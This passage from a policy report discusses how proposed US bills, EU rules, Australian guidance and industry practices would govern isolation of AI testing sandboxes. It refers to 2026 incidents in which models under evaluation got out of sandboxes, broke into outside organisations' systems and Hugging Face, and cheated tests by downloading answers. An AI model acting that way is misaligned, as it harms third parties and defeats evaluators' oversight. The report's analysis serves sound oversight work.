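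The bill's exclusion for testing might not cover an attack on a third party's server. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and a sandbox with an open internet connection is arguably not one. But a test that fails this definition could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A better argument is that the test ended at its intended boundary, so an attack beyond that boundary was not part of the test. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to actions that affect only the systems in the exercise.

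Without the exclusion, several of the 2026 incidents might qualify. The bill lists conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill would still apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so a testing start-up would almost certainly have no duty to report.

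Moran's other proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also drafted for the House of Representatives, has a much narrower exception. A developer would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about behaviour that includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. It could leave out such behaviour only if all of the following were true:

- An evaluation designed to produce the behaviour was its sole cause.
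- The model was not in production use.
- The behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in production.

Irregular designed its exercises to make models attack fictional companies, and a developer would struggle to argue that they were meant to produce attacks on real ones. So under the draft's wording, at least the break-ins at outside organisations during Irregular's tests would probably have been reportable, if the department had designated the models as covered. The draft also includes near misses in which only luck or a third party's conduct prevented serious harm. The AISI incident was similar, in that members of the public stopped malicious code. But the clause requires a serious risk to national security or public safety, and an attack on one small software project might not meet that threshold.

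The seven days start when the developer knows of the behaviour or reasonably believes that it has occurred. The draft does not require developers to search for it. If Anthropic had never reviewed its old transcripts, it might have had nothing to report. A partner that found an intrusion first would have no duty of its own under the bill. A reporting law therefore needs to require monitoring too, or its burden will fall most heavily on the companies that search most thoroughly.

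The draft also bars using a report in lawsuits or enforcement actions against the company that submitted it, although a victim could still sue on other evidence. This should encourage frank reports. But the reports would be exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws, so other testers might never learn which setting had failed.

### Public guidance

The closest official guidance is Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where agents can run code or use networks, or where the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which is sensible because an engineer may be able to close a connection but not to delay an evaluation until somebody has checked the connection. One of its key actions is to test the emergency shutdown, so that operators know in advance that they can isolate a system.

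Other agencies have concentrated on related problems. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), cyber security authorities from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published a joint guide in May 2026 on the adoption of AI agents in general. CAISI recommends practices to help evaluators detect and prevent cheating. These would help a tester notice that an agent had downloaded the answers, but they are not a procedure for sealing a sandbox.

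### Test results and written assurances

Most of these measures would leave an operator free to rely on an isolation claim that nobody had tested.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Test result or written assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditions | Partners that test its models with reduced safeguards | A test before every evaluation, though Anthropic may receive only the partner's assurance |
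| OpenAI's review | OpenAI and its partners | Unpublished |
| Irregular's white paper | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Unpublished |
| EU AI Act | Developers of advanced models | A risk assessment, which need not include an isolation test unless regulators ask for one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | A written report after an incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | A written report after an incident |
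| Certification on the payment-card model | Whoever runs the sandbox | A result from an independent tester |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular favour shared practices that the industry develops itself. These can take effect faster than legislation. Anthropic's conditions were in force within about a month of its first disclosure, whereas the US bills would give agencies months after enactment to write the rules. Companies can also revise their practices whenever a new model finds another way out of its sandbox. But a company can drop a voluntary check when a deadline approaches.

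Supporters of regulation want duties that a company cannot drop. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that Europe should have clearer rules, backed by enforcement and fines large enough to deter, but should not ban research. Daniel Ho of Stanford University had argued before the incidents that governments should combine testing before release with reports of harmful events, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Regulators could learn from such reports which faults recur. However, neither House bill would require anyone to try making an outside connection before a run.

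An independent body could certify isolation. The payment-card industry already requires testers to be organisationally independent, and the same approach could suit a platform like Irregular's, where one inspection would serve every developer that used it. But a certificate goes out of date quickly, so an inspector would do more good by checking the tester's procedure, for example by planting a fault to see whether the tester finds it, and leaving the tester to run its own probes before every evaluation.

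Heavy requirements could also reduce outside testing. OpenAI says it wants to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation while testers improve their practices. After its July incident, AISI needed about two months, several teams and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to resume most of its evaluations. A university group or a small company might give up instead. If the rules applied only to outside testers, developers might do more of the testing themselves, with fewer outsiders to check the results. That would not necessarily be safer, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own sandboxes.

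Lawmakers could limit the burden by tying the duty to the danger of the evaluation. Anthropic's conditions do this to some extent, because they apply to cyber evaluations of models with reduced safeguards but not to customers who use the protected versions. A group that asks a public model to answer written questions has little to isolate, but one that tells an unprotected model to break into computers should be able to produce a recent isolation test result.
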